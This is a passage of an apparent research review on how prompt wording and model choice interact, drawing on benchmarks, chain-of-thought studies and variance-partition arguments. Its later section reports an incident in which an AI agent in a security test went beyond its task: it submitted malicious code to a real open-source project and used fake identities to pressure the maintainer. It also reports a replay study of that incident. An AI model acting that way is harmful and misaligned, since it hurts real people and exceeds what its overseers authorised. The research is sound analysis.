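The tasks came from PACT, a benchmark that tests whether office assistants follow company rules under pressure. Kang and colleagues used one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains. Each scenario appeared under four pressure conditions (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or an argument that the rule does not apply), with and without an explicit order to comply, for 96 items in total. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose from a list of actions, and finally answered an objection to its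 choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the final choices complied with the rules, and the measure is the share it judged compliant.

GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each ran every item five times under four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs:

- *Baseline*: the persona and memories, plus PACT's own role and rules.
- *Reload*: the same text in a fresh session, to measure how much results vary by chance.
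- *Naked*: only PACT's role and rules.
- *Anchored*: the baseline text plus a note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not.

### The same files on three models

The files helped one model much more than the others:

| Compliance (per cent) | Without files | With files | Effect in points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 94.0 | 93.8 | −0.2 (−2.9 to +2.3) |
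| Gemma | 91.2 | 97.1 | +5.8 (+3.3 to +8.7) |
| DeepSeek | 93.3 | 94.5 | +1.2 (−2.1 to +4.8) |

The rates for GLM and DeepSeek without files are calculated by subtraction from the published figures. Kang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model because it is significant only for Gemma. As with the essay graders, this doesn't test whether the effects differ between models, but the intervals allow a rough test. The effect on Gemma is 6.0 points larger than on GLM, about three standard errors, and 4.6 points larger than on DeepSeek, about two. So there is good evidence that the effect differs between Gemma and GLM, and weaker evidence that it differs between Gemma and DeepSeek.

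Averaged over the two columns, the three models comply almost equally often, at 93.9, 94.2 and 93.9 per cent. The model's main effect is therefore close to zero, and the interaction accounts for more than half of the variance between the six cells, although sampling noise inflates that share. Which model is most compliant in this table depends on whether the models have the files.

Kang and colleagues also report that the files change the ranking. They compare Gemma without the files (91.2) to GLM with them (93.8), but that changes both the model and the files. The proper comparison is with GLM without the files (94.0). Gemma trails GLM by 2.8 points without the files and leads by 3.3 with them, and no change of scale can remove this reversal.

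The reversal is less certain than the interaction. Gemma's lead with the files is significant (0.7 to 6.2), but its deficit without them is just over 1.5 standard errors. The reversal also depends on how one treats unclear answers. Kang and colleagues excluded final answers that the judge could not classify. There were 13 to 20 of these per condition for GLM, but only 4 across all four conditions for Gemma. If they counted as violations, GLM's rate without the files would fall to between 90.1 and 91.5 per cent, about level with Gemma's. The interaction is less sensitive to this choice because GLM lost a similar number of answers with and without the files.

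The files' effect on Gemma was largest, at 10.0 points, when someone argued that the rule did not apply. Kang and colleagues suggest that the memories of resisting pressure may have helped. But one of those memories is about a manager's request, and the files' effect was smallest, at 2.5 points, when the pressure came from a manager. The intervals are too wide to say much about either figure.

High compliance without the files also limits what the experiment can show. PACT's prompt already included an instruction to follow the rules, and each model's first answer, which stayed in the conversation, included a promise to do so. The files therefore added little new information and could improve at most 9 per cent of the choices. Files that describe something the rest of the prompt doesn't specify, such as a tone of voice, could have a larger effect on all three models.

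The task matters too. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) describes an experiment with ten personas and three task narratives. The narrative explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in how often agents read, talked or ran tests as the persona did. Yet within one narrative, a Llama model's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the persona. A persona's effect therefore depends on both the model and the task. Kang and colleagues tested only one set of files on one benchmark.

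### Changing the model

To measure drift, Kang and colleagues compared each pair of models with the files in place, and checked whether the difference exceeded the variation between baseline and reload:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |
| GLM, reloaded | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
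| Gemma, reloaded | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, reloaded | +0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |

They conclude that an agent's identity survives some changes of model and not others. The evidence for both claims is weak. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and correcting for the three pairs would make the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek non-significant and the one between GLM and Gemma borderline. Gemma's gain from the files would still be clearly significant. The interval for the difference between GLM and DeepSeek extends to 3.5 points, which is more than the difference they count as drift between GLM and Gemma. Equal rates of rule-breaking also don't imply the same decisions. GLM broke the rules in 6.2 per cent of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5, so if they did so on different items, they would disagree in nearly 12 per cent.

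GLM and DeepSeek differ by 0.7 points with or without the files, so even if the two models do behave alike, the files are probably not the reason.

Another of the paper's tests is meant to show whether the files or the model dominate after a change of model. It takes the new model's compliance when the files are loaded and compares it to the old model's compliance with the files loaded and to the new model's without them. If the old model's figure is closer, the files dominate. By this test they dominate when Gemma replaces GLM, since Gemma's 97.1 with the files is closer to GLM's baseline of 93.8 than to Gemma's 91.2 without them. But the files moved Gemma from 2.6 points below GLM's baseline to 3.3 points above it, so they had a strong effect without making Gemma more like the agent it replaced.

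The anchoring note did not significantly change any model's compliance, which moved by +1.5 points on GLM, −1.4 on Gemma and −0.6 on DeepSeek. But the note was meant to keep the agent the same across models, so the gap between models is a better measure of whether it worked. Between GLM and Gemma, that gap fell from 3.3 points to 0.4. The drop is about one and a half standard errors and may well be chance, but a larger experiment should test for it.

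None of these differences appeared in what the agents said about themselves. Every answer scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of commitment to the rules, including answers from models without the files. An operator who checked a new model by asking it about its principles would have found no change. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the question was so easy to answer well that it could not have revealed any difference, and that a more specific question might have.

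### One instruction, two readouts

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) varied the description of the user, whereas the files in Kang and colleagues' experiment described the agent. It tested whether one instruction could make six models treat users more alike. The instruction was to give every user the same core facts where relevant, including the names of prescription drugs, while adapting the tone freely. Twelve invented users, aged 16 to 68 and with different levels of expertise, asked four questions about giving up smoking. Each model answered each user's questions five times with the instruction and five times without it, for a total of 2,880 responses.

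The table shows the percentage-point gap between the age groups that heard about prescription drugs most and least often, and the average number of facts out of seven. The fact counts leave out a question about pregnancy, for which the instruction made an exception.

| Model | Age gap before | Age gap after | Facts before | Facts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 7 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
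| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 2 | 3.71 | 5.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 2 | 5.01 | 5.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 10 | 4.41 | 5.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 5 | 4.86 | 6.05 |
| Grok 4.3 | 45 | 10 | 6.14 | 5.53 |

The gap narrowed on every model, but the number of facts rose on four models, barely changed on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell on Grok, which went from first place to third. Whether the instruction acts in the same direction on every model therefore depends on which effect one measures.

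Much of Grok's loss comes from how the researchers counted facts. One of the seven facts was stopping "cold turkey", without any aid, and Yousefi and colleagues say the instruction ruled out such methods. Grok's mentions of it fell from 56 to 4 per cent of responses, which accounts for about 0.52 of the 0.61 facts lost. Its mentions of health risks also fell, from 83 to 63 per cent, even though the instruction asked for them. Yousefi and colleagues attribute this to Grok's answers getting shorter, from 622 words to 296.

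The instruction seems to have pulled the models towards a common level instead of adding a fixed amount. Claude Sonnet's short answers grew from 199 words to 350, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's long ones shrank from 1,117 to 456. Adding one fixed prompt effect to each model's own effect cannot describe a prompt that raises the measurement for some models and lowers it for others, although the result is easy to predict from each model's starting level.

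A smaller age gap does not necessarily mean better advice. The drugs are not approved for adolescents, and the scoring software counted a drug's name whether the answer recommended it or warned against it.

### What carries over in memory

Memory files hold facts as well as character, and facts are easier to test. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each turn 48 invented histories into memories, then had each model answer questions using both sets of memories. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training.

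When the memories were free-form notes, accuracy in per cent was:

| | Llama's notes | Qwen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama answers | 37.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen answers | 33.9 | 47.2 |

Qwen's notes are better than Llama's for both models. Llama gained 9.9 points when it inherited Qwen's notes, and Qwen lost 13.3 when it inherited Llama's. These two measures of the advantage of Qwen's notes differ by 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error if the four underlying estimates are independent, so the effects of writer and reader are close to additive. Goyal and Ray describe such notes as closely tied to the model that wrote them, because moving them had opposite effects in the two directions, but a difference in quality that carries over from one reader to the other would have the same result.

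Other results support this reading. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 86 per cent of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 65 per cent. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 per cent of the notes' shortfall in accuracy to information lost when the notes were written, and having Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in its own style did not help. *MemCollab* (2026) proposes that inherited memories can also harm performance because they mix reusable knowledge with the biases of the model that produced them.

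Even the writer's effect disappeared when the models had to record facts as entries in a fixed structure, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Llama scored about 85 per cent and Qwen about 99 per cent, whichever model had filled in the entries. However, Goyal and Ray designed the structure for these histories, and a persona's style or principles would be much harder to reduce to such entries.

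### Character that stays with the model

Agents on different models can remain recognizably different even when their personas match. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 simulations of a social network with five open models. They took personas from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents, and rotated them across the models. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. Within a given starting set-up, reassigning personas to models never reversed the direction of either model's effect, so gpt-oss's advantage looks like a main effect of the model.

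Its size relative to the persona's effect is less clear. The shares of the variance in comments per post, in per cent, were:

| Models in the network | Model | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| Three | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| Four | 31.7 | 5.6 |

Roytburg and Ippolito take this as a sign that models matter more as networks become more diverse. Part of the increase probably comes from which models were present. The most and least popular models, gpt-oss and Magistral, appear together in one in ten of the possible pairs, three in ten of the possible trios, and every four-model network they ran.

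Word choice identified the model behind an agent 92 per cent of the time and the persona 33 per cent of the time. There were many more personas than models, though, and 33 per cent is 14 times the rate expected from guessing, so the persona also clearly affected word choice.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for behavioural traits in existing records of agents at work. They collected 345,667 records and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. From 318 measures of behaviour and language, they kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models, then reduced these to six traits. For example, a "planful" agent states its next step almost every time, and a "responsible" one writes as if working with the reader, using words such as "we" and "please".

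For the 79 measures, differences between models accounted for roughly 10 to 49 per cent of the variance, after an adjustment for task and harness. That is substantial, but the selection guarantees some of it, since Zhao and colleagues dropped every measure below 10 per cent. They made the adjustment with an additive equation:

y = constant + task + harness + model + residual

The equation has no term for a harness that makes one model plan more and another plan less. Zhao and colleagues checked that the differences between models persist from task to task, but report no similar check across harnesses. In concluding that traits hold across harnesses, they therefore assume that each harness shifts every model equally. Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench gives a reason to doubt this, because a harness's effect on task scores depended on the model.

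The traits were also barely related to how models describe themselves. The "energetic" trait correlated at only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion, and no correlation between a trait and a questionnaire score was significant after correction for multiple testing. Measurement error may explain some of this, at least for the two traits based on actions, because GPT-OSS-120B labelled the actions and its agreement with a human annotator was low (a kappa of 0.30).

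The published scores include a rough test of how repeatable the traits are. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once with a release date in its name and once without, and the two entries are probably the same model in different collections of records. Their scores differ by 0.7 standard deviations or less on five of the six traits, but by three on "absolutist", which reflects words such as "never" and "always".

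## Where the splits hold, where they fail, and why

The seven cases differ in what was divided and in the units used for the interaction, so the sizes in the fourth column below aren't on a common scale.

| Case | What the researchers divided | Readout | Size of the interaction between prompt and model | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators, Jahani and colleagues | The gain from a new model and new prompts | Similarity to a target image | 0.0060 of a gain of 0.0164 | None |
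| Idea generation, Haase and colleagues | The variance over 12 models and 10 prompts | Originality; number of ideas | 12 per cent of the variance; 11 per cent | Ranks and signs |
| Essay grading, Corsi and colleagues | The variance over three parts of the prompt, one model at a time | Error against examiners' marks | Not estimated | Not tested |
| Optimised prompts, Faisal and colleagues | The gain on a prompt's own model and on others | Accuracy on programming tasks | 2.2 of 3.5 points did not carry over | Signs |
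| Small cues, Boix-Adsera and Tessler | The effects of text fragments, one model at a time | Log-odds of an answer | Not estimated | Signs, for a minority of model pairs |
| Fixed points, Vera Zúñiga | The effect of one prefix on six models | Share of starts ending on a fixed point | 72 per cent of the variance between cells | Ranks and signs |
| Persona and memory files, Kang and colleagues | The effects of the files and the model | Share of choices that follow the rules | Over half of the variance between cells | Ranks, uncertainly |

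### Where an additive description works

An additive description did best on originality, where it reproduced about 86 per cent of the variance between cells, and worst on fixed points. It tends to work better for averages over many items than for single items, because interactions can cancel out. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Each question was asked 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". Accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. A single term for politeness would therefore describe GPT-4o's total score well but not its answers to many individual questions.

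Averaging removes an interaction only if its direction varies across the items being averaged. The fixed-point share is an average over 96 starts, but its interaction is still very large because the prefix moved most starts the same way on any one model. The image scores are averages over thousands of prompts, and the interaction still makes up more than a third of the gain.

Additive descriptions also seem to fit better when the prompts are similar, but mainly because rewording a prompt changes little. In the creativity study, the interaction accounted for 6 per cent of the variance in originality between cells when the prompts were minor rewordings, and 14 per cent when they were different strategies. But as a share of the prompt's main effect and the interaction combined, the interaction was larger for the rewordings (6 out of 17, or about 35 per cent) than for the strategies (14 out of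 58, or about 24 per cent). A larger share of the effect of rewording was therefore specific to the model, which would explain why seven models barely agreed on the best paraphrase of a request.

A logarithmic scale helps when the models start at very different levels, as they did in the number of ideas. The log-odds scale gave good additive fits for small cues, but only within one model. Chlenski and colleagues found little agreement between models on the effects of new instructions, even in log-odds.

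A prompt change with a small average effect is the most likely to reverse direction on some models. Suppose that it raises the readout by μ on average, and that its effects on different models follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The share of models on which it lowers the readout is then

Φ(−μ/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 2 per cent if μ is twice τ, 16 per cent if the two are equal, 31 per cent if μ is half of τ, and 50 per cent if μ is zero. The recommendation prompts from Kusano and colleagues follow this order. For Rephrase, μ was about twice τ, and the prompt harmed none of the five models. For Step-Back, μ was 0.4 times τ, and it harmed one. For ReAct, μ was almost zero, and it harmed three.

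A small average effect can also mean that the prompt has little effect on any model, as with the average errors in the classroom ratings. In that case, an additive description is adequate.

### A gradient times a change in hidden state

A prompt has no effect until a model's weights process it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use a standard approximation from calculus that shows where the weights come in. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The final hidden state at the last token determines the probabilities of the next one. Let h₀ be the hidden state at the last token under one prompt, h₁ the hidden state under another, and π(y) the probability of a particular next token y. Then

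log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ gᵀ(h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the log-probability of y changes as each number in h₀ changes. The product on the right is the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of h₁ − h₀. The approximation is first-order, meaning it leaves out terms with squares and higher powers of the difference.

Both g and h₁ − h₀ depend on the model. The layers up to the hidden state turn the two prompts into h₀ and h₁, and the later layers determine g. An additive split between prompt and model on this scale requires gᵀ(h₁ − h₀) to be the same for every model, which the equation does not guarantee.

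Within one model, the same equation implies that effects add when the changes to the hidden state are small enough for g to stay roughly constant. If one edit moves the hidden state by d₁, another moves it by d₂, and both together move it by d₁ + d₂, the combined effect is gᵀd₁ + gᵀd₂.

Liu and Chu tested 11 small open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, using 12 templates and 500 examples from each of several datasets. They also replaced single words in a template with synonyms and measured how far the hidden state moved. On Pythia-1B, changes to the second half of the template moved it further than changes to the first half, while on Qwen1.5-4B the reverse was true. The same edits therefore rank differently in different models even before the gradient is taken into account, although this result rests on only three variants of each kind of edit.

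The approximation also gives an upper limit on the size of the effect:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The length of the gradient shrank, but the product of that length and the distance still rose. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier brings pictures of the same class together, and that this is why wording matters so much.

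That comparison is weak. For the image classifier, they rescaled all vectors to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. The distance of 70 in Llama comes from vectors they had not rescaled, so it could grow just because the hidden states get longer. A high upper limit also doesn't imply a large effect. Their intervention is better evidence. When they forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording.

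The upper limit also leaves out the direction of the effect. The exact value of gᵀ(h₁ − h₀) is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The new prompt makes y more likely if the angle is less than 90 degrees and less likely if it is more than 90 degrees. Two models with the same upper limit can therefore react in opposite directions.

### Context as a change of weights

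*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows exactly how the effect of a context depends on the weights in a transformer block, the unit that most language models repeat. A block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, followed by a small neural network that first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W.

Take one token, and let a be the attention layer's output for it without the context. With the context, the output becomes a + δ, so the network computes W(a + δ) instead of Wa. The same result follows without the context if the matrix changes from W to W + ΔW, where

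ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Other updates would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

The original matrix W appears on the right-hand side. Even if a context has the same effect on the attention layers of two models, so that a and δ are equal, it corresponds to different updates when their matrices differ. Suppose that a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1) in both models:

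| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (1, −2) and (0, 1) |
| Result without the context, Wa | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Effect of the context, Wδ | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Rows of ΔW | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | (−2, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Result with the context, (W + ΔW)a | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Suppose also that the first number in each result is the log-odds of answering "yes". Without the context, both models answer "yes" with a probability of 0.73. The context raises this to 0.95 in model 1 and lowers it to 0.27 in model 2. The effect has opposite signs in the two models, but testing them without the context would not have revealed this because their results were identical.

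Real models also differ in a and δ, because each has its own attention weights. Most transformers also add each layer's input back to its output, so the full version of the result includes a change to a vector as well as to the matrix. Dherin and colleagues checked this version on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on simple numerical prediction tasks. The model's outputs with the context matched its outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million.

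The result is an algebraic identity, which limits what we can conclude from it. It holds for any weights, including those of an untrained model, so it doesn't depend on what a model learns. The model also never computes the update. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result, again with a rank-one update, and leaves models trained on language for future study.

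The update also changes from token to token, because a and δ do, so in general no single change of weights can reproduce a context exactly, even within one model. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a fixed, approximate update by fitting it to between 1 and 100 different inputs in a one-layer model. The update became more accurate on new inputs as the number of fitted inputs grew. A prompt's effect on one model is thus itself an average over the inputs that follow it, which is consistent with the large differences between individual questions in the politeness experiment.

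### Instructions that training makes redundant

Two models can also react differently to an instruction because one of them would do the same thing without it. The best-studied example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means instructing a model to reason step by step before it answers. Reasoning models are already trained to do this.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and asked each one 25 times per condition. The changes in average accuracy, in per cent, included:

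| Model | Type | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Non-reasoning | +13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Non-reasoning | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Non-reasoning | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

An additive split would require the same effect in all six rows. Redundancy plausibly explains the small effects in the lower half of the table, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini gained so little or why Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse.

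The sign of the effect can also depend on how one defines success. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts, the step-by-step instruction raised Sonnet 3.5's score by 10.1 per cent and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2 per cent. They suggest that reasoning helps with hard questions but makes answers more variable, which causes occasional errors on easy ones.

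Many of the non-reasoning models also reasoned step by step when given no instruction about it. The gain from chain-of-thought therefore depends on what researchers compare it with. To measure how much this matters, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared chain-of-thought with two kinds of direct answer. For a *requested* answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a *forced* answer, they wrote the beginning of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

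On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 43 per cent of the requested answers from 29 open models ran past 16 tokens. About two thirds of these long answers contained reasoning, although the prompt had asked for none. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, the most accurate model tested, gave long answers to 79 per cent of the questions. Chain-of-thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones.

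Ariel and colleagues propose a simple formula for the difference. If w is the share of requested answers that are long, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. The formula assumes that long answers score about as well as chain-of-thought answers, so the instruction can only help with the remaining short ones. Both w and the gain over forced answers depend on the model, so the formula doesn't isolate an effect of the instruction. It does show how a model's existing behaviour can reduce that effect.

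A further experiment that held the model fixed supports this explanation. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer. The versions changed w substantially in 13 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 15 on MATH-500. In all of these models, accuracy on requested answers rose with w, while accuracy on forced answers stayed about the same.

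Switching from requested to forced answers also reversed which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought for 20 per cent of pairs on GSM8K and 21 per cent on MATH-500. Two random templates with the same kind of direct answer agreed on which model gained more for 92 to 96 per cent of pairs. A table of gains can therefore look stable across many templates and still depend heavily on the baseline prompt.

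The choice of baseline can reverse an average effect. Ariel and colleagues showed the models five solved GSM8K problems, with answers but no working, before the real question. This lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when answers were requested and raised it by 2.87 points when they were forced. Forcing an answer already prevented spontaneous reasoning, but when answers were requested, the examples almost stopped it, reducing w from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent.

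Researchers can no longer avoid the problem by switching reasoning off in the newest systems. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models from three leading developers have no option to do so.

### What the equations leave open

Liu and Chu's approximation and Dherin and colleagues' identity show how prompt and model can interact, but they don't show that a prompt's effect will differ between any two models. Different weights can produce the same response. Swapping the two internal coordinates of model 1 from the example above gives a = (0, 1), δ = (1, 0) and a W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0). The update also changes, to a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 1). But the results are still (1, 0) without the context and (3, 1) with it, and no prompt could distinguish this model from model 1.

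Real models differ in more than the order of their coordinates, but similar training can still make models with different weights behave similarly. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that extreme prompts kept their direction on most pairs of models, especially within a family. GLM and DeepSeek, which come from different developers, may be another example, since they followed the rules about equally often in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

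The equations also don't predict the sign or size of an interaction before someone runs the model. Liu and Chu's approximation requires h₁, which a researcher gets by running the model on the new prompt up to the layer in question. Running the remaining layers would give the new probability exactly. Dherin and colleagues' update requires δ, which also takes a run with the context. Neither equation can predict the result for an untested pair of model and prompt from the results for other pairs.

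*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) reports a difference between models that would have been hard to foresee. Naming a creativity test in the prompt improved the scores of some models, including Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, and worsened those of a small DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that a model's creativity may partly depend on how it interacts with the prompt, but this describes the result more than it explains it. Vera Zúñiga tried to predict the direction of a prefix's effect from the strength of attention sinks and did no better than chance.

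Prediction works better when researchers measure a behaviour directly related to the instruction. Ariel and colleagues used their formula to predict how 29 models would rank by their gain over requested answers. On MATH-500, it put 24 of the 406 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 for the uncorrected gain over forced answers. On GSM8K, the errors fell from 83 to 48. Estimating w takes only about 50 questions per model and no answer key, because it only requires counting tokens. But the correction did not help on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The answers there are often long names, so a long answer is not a sign of reasoning.

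## Whether a behaviour can be credited to the prompt or to the model

The usual test for whether one thing caused another is counterfactual, meaning it checks whether the outcome would still have happened without the supposed cause. Suppose that model A shows a behaviour on prompt p but not on prompt q, and that model B does not show it on p. Switching to q or to B would have prevented the behaviour, so the prompt and the model are both causes, and the test provides no way to determine how much of the behaviour is due to each.

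A security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is a good case for applying this. In July 2026 the institute gave seven models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

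### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet. When an agent's record grows too long, the model condenses it into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and had models continue from the edited version.

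One hypothesis was that Mythos 5 attacked because the text had misled it. The model had described its targets as simulated, and its own summary called them "personas". To test this, the researchers removed the misleading wording and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were outside the authorized targets and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples that had every clarification. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

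They then varied the model. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not continue the attack in any of its 225 samples.

With all 16 clarifications in place, adding the prohibition lowers the attack rate by 88 percentage points, and replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5 lowers it by 100. These reductions add up to 188 per cent of the behaviour, so they can't be shares of it. Scaling them down to total 100 per cent would require a convention, like the equal split used in the Shapley average for the image generators.

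Whether the attack can be credited to the model also depends on which model would replace it. Most of the other models in the replay continued the attack in some samples, so swapping Mythos 5 for one of them would not reliably have prevented it. "The model caused it" therefore means something like "it happened because the model was Mythos 5 and not Opus 5.5". The prompt's effect likewise depends on the alternative text, since 16 pieces of information made no difference but a direct order made a large one.

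The test can also miss causes. If either of two lines in a prompt is enough to produce a behaviour, deleting only one changes nothing, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is a good reason to make many edits at once, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, because the misleading details left after a single correction could still have caused the attack.

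Whether a behaviour occurs can depend on chance as well as on the prompt and the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The instructions were not identical in every run, but in some of the nine, a different draw of tokens might have been enough to prevent the behaviour.

When an agent's run is replayed with a different model, much of the prompt is text that the original model wrote. The summary given to Opus 5.5 listed a fake account that Mythos 5 had already set up and the next steps Mythos 5 had planned. The replay therefore shows whether Opus 5.5 would continue an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, not whether it would have started one. If an operator had used Opus 5.5 from the beginning, every later summary would have been different too.

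### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists had this dispute half a century earlier, over how much of the variation in IQ was due to genes. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), Richard Lewontin argued that variance components can't answer such a question. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd.

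His technical point concerns the *norm of reaction*, the curve showing how one genotype turns out across a range of environments. A model's equivalent is its row in the table of models and prompts. An analysis of variance averages over these curves, weighted by how common each genotype and environment is in the population studied. The shares of variance credited to genotype and environment can therefore change even if none of the curves do.

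The replay figures can be used to see how far. Suppose that half of a company's agents run on Mythos 5 and half on Opus 5.5, and that the prohibition appears equally often with both. Mythos 5 attacks in 100 per cent of runs without the prohibition and 12 per cent with it. Opus 5.5 never attacks without it, and we can safely assume that it wouldn't attack with it either. The shares of the variance between cells, in per cent, are then:

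| Prompts that include the prohibition | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 86 | 7 | 7 |
| 50 per cent | 45 | 28 | 28 |
| 90 per cent | 24 | 38 | 38 |

In the bottle experiment, the shares changed when different prompts went into the analysis. Here the two prompts stay the same, and only their frequency changes. An analyst in the first company would report that the model matters about twelve times as much as the prompt, while an analyst in the third would report that the prompt matters more. Yet each model responds to the prohibition in exactly the same way in both companies. Lewontin concluded that an analysis of variance describes one population in one set of conditions, and that finding causes requires studying the curves.

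### In defence of local shares

Defenders of variance shares reply that a fact about one population can still be a causal fact. C. Kenneth Waters, in *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007), distinguishes factors that could make a difference to an outcome from those that actually do in a given population. If all of a company's agents run on Mythos 5 and only some of their prompts include the prohibition, the prohibition actually makes the difference between them, although the model is a cause of every attack. Neven Sesardić, in *Making Sense of Heritability* (2005), argues that critics have to show that strong interactions exist, because their mere possibility doesn't make an estimate useless.

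A local share also has an exact interpretation. If models and prompts are paired independently, the model's variance component equals

Var(y) − average over models of Var(y within one model)

The model's share is therefore the proportion of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone switched to one model drawn at random from those in use. In the first company, the variance would fall by 71 per cent if everyone switched to Mythos 5 and by 100 per cent if everyone switched to Opus 5.5, so the model's share is the average of the two, 86 per cent.

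Outside an experiment, it is hard to ensure that prompts are independent of models. A cautious operator might add prohibitions mainly to the models it distrusts, and those models would then look safer in the logs than they are. Geneticists have the same problem when genotypes and environments are correlated.

Lewontin and his critics disagree less than it may seem. His critics defend the statement for one population, while Lewontin argues that it stops being true when the mix changes. For prompts and models, the defence works best for a real population, such as all the requests a company handled last month. It works less well for a benchmark, whose prompts are rarely a sample of anyone's requests.

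### Statements that don't need shares

Much of what people want to know can be put without dividing the behaviour at all. Four kinds of statement survive the objections so far, each with its own requirements:

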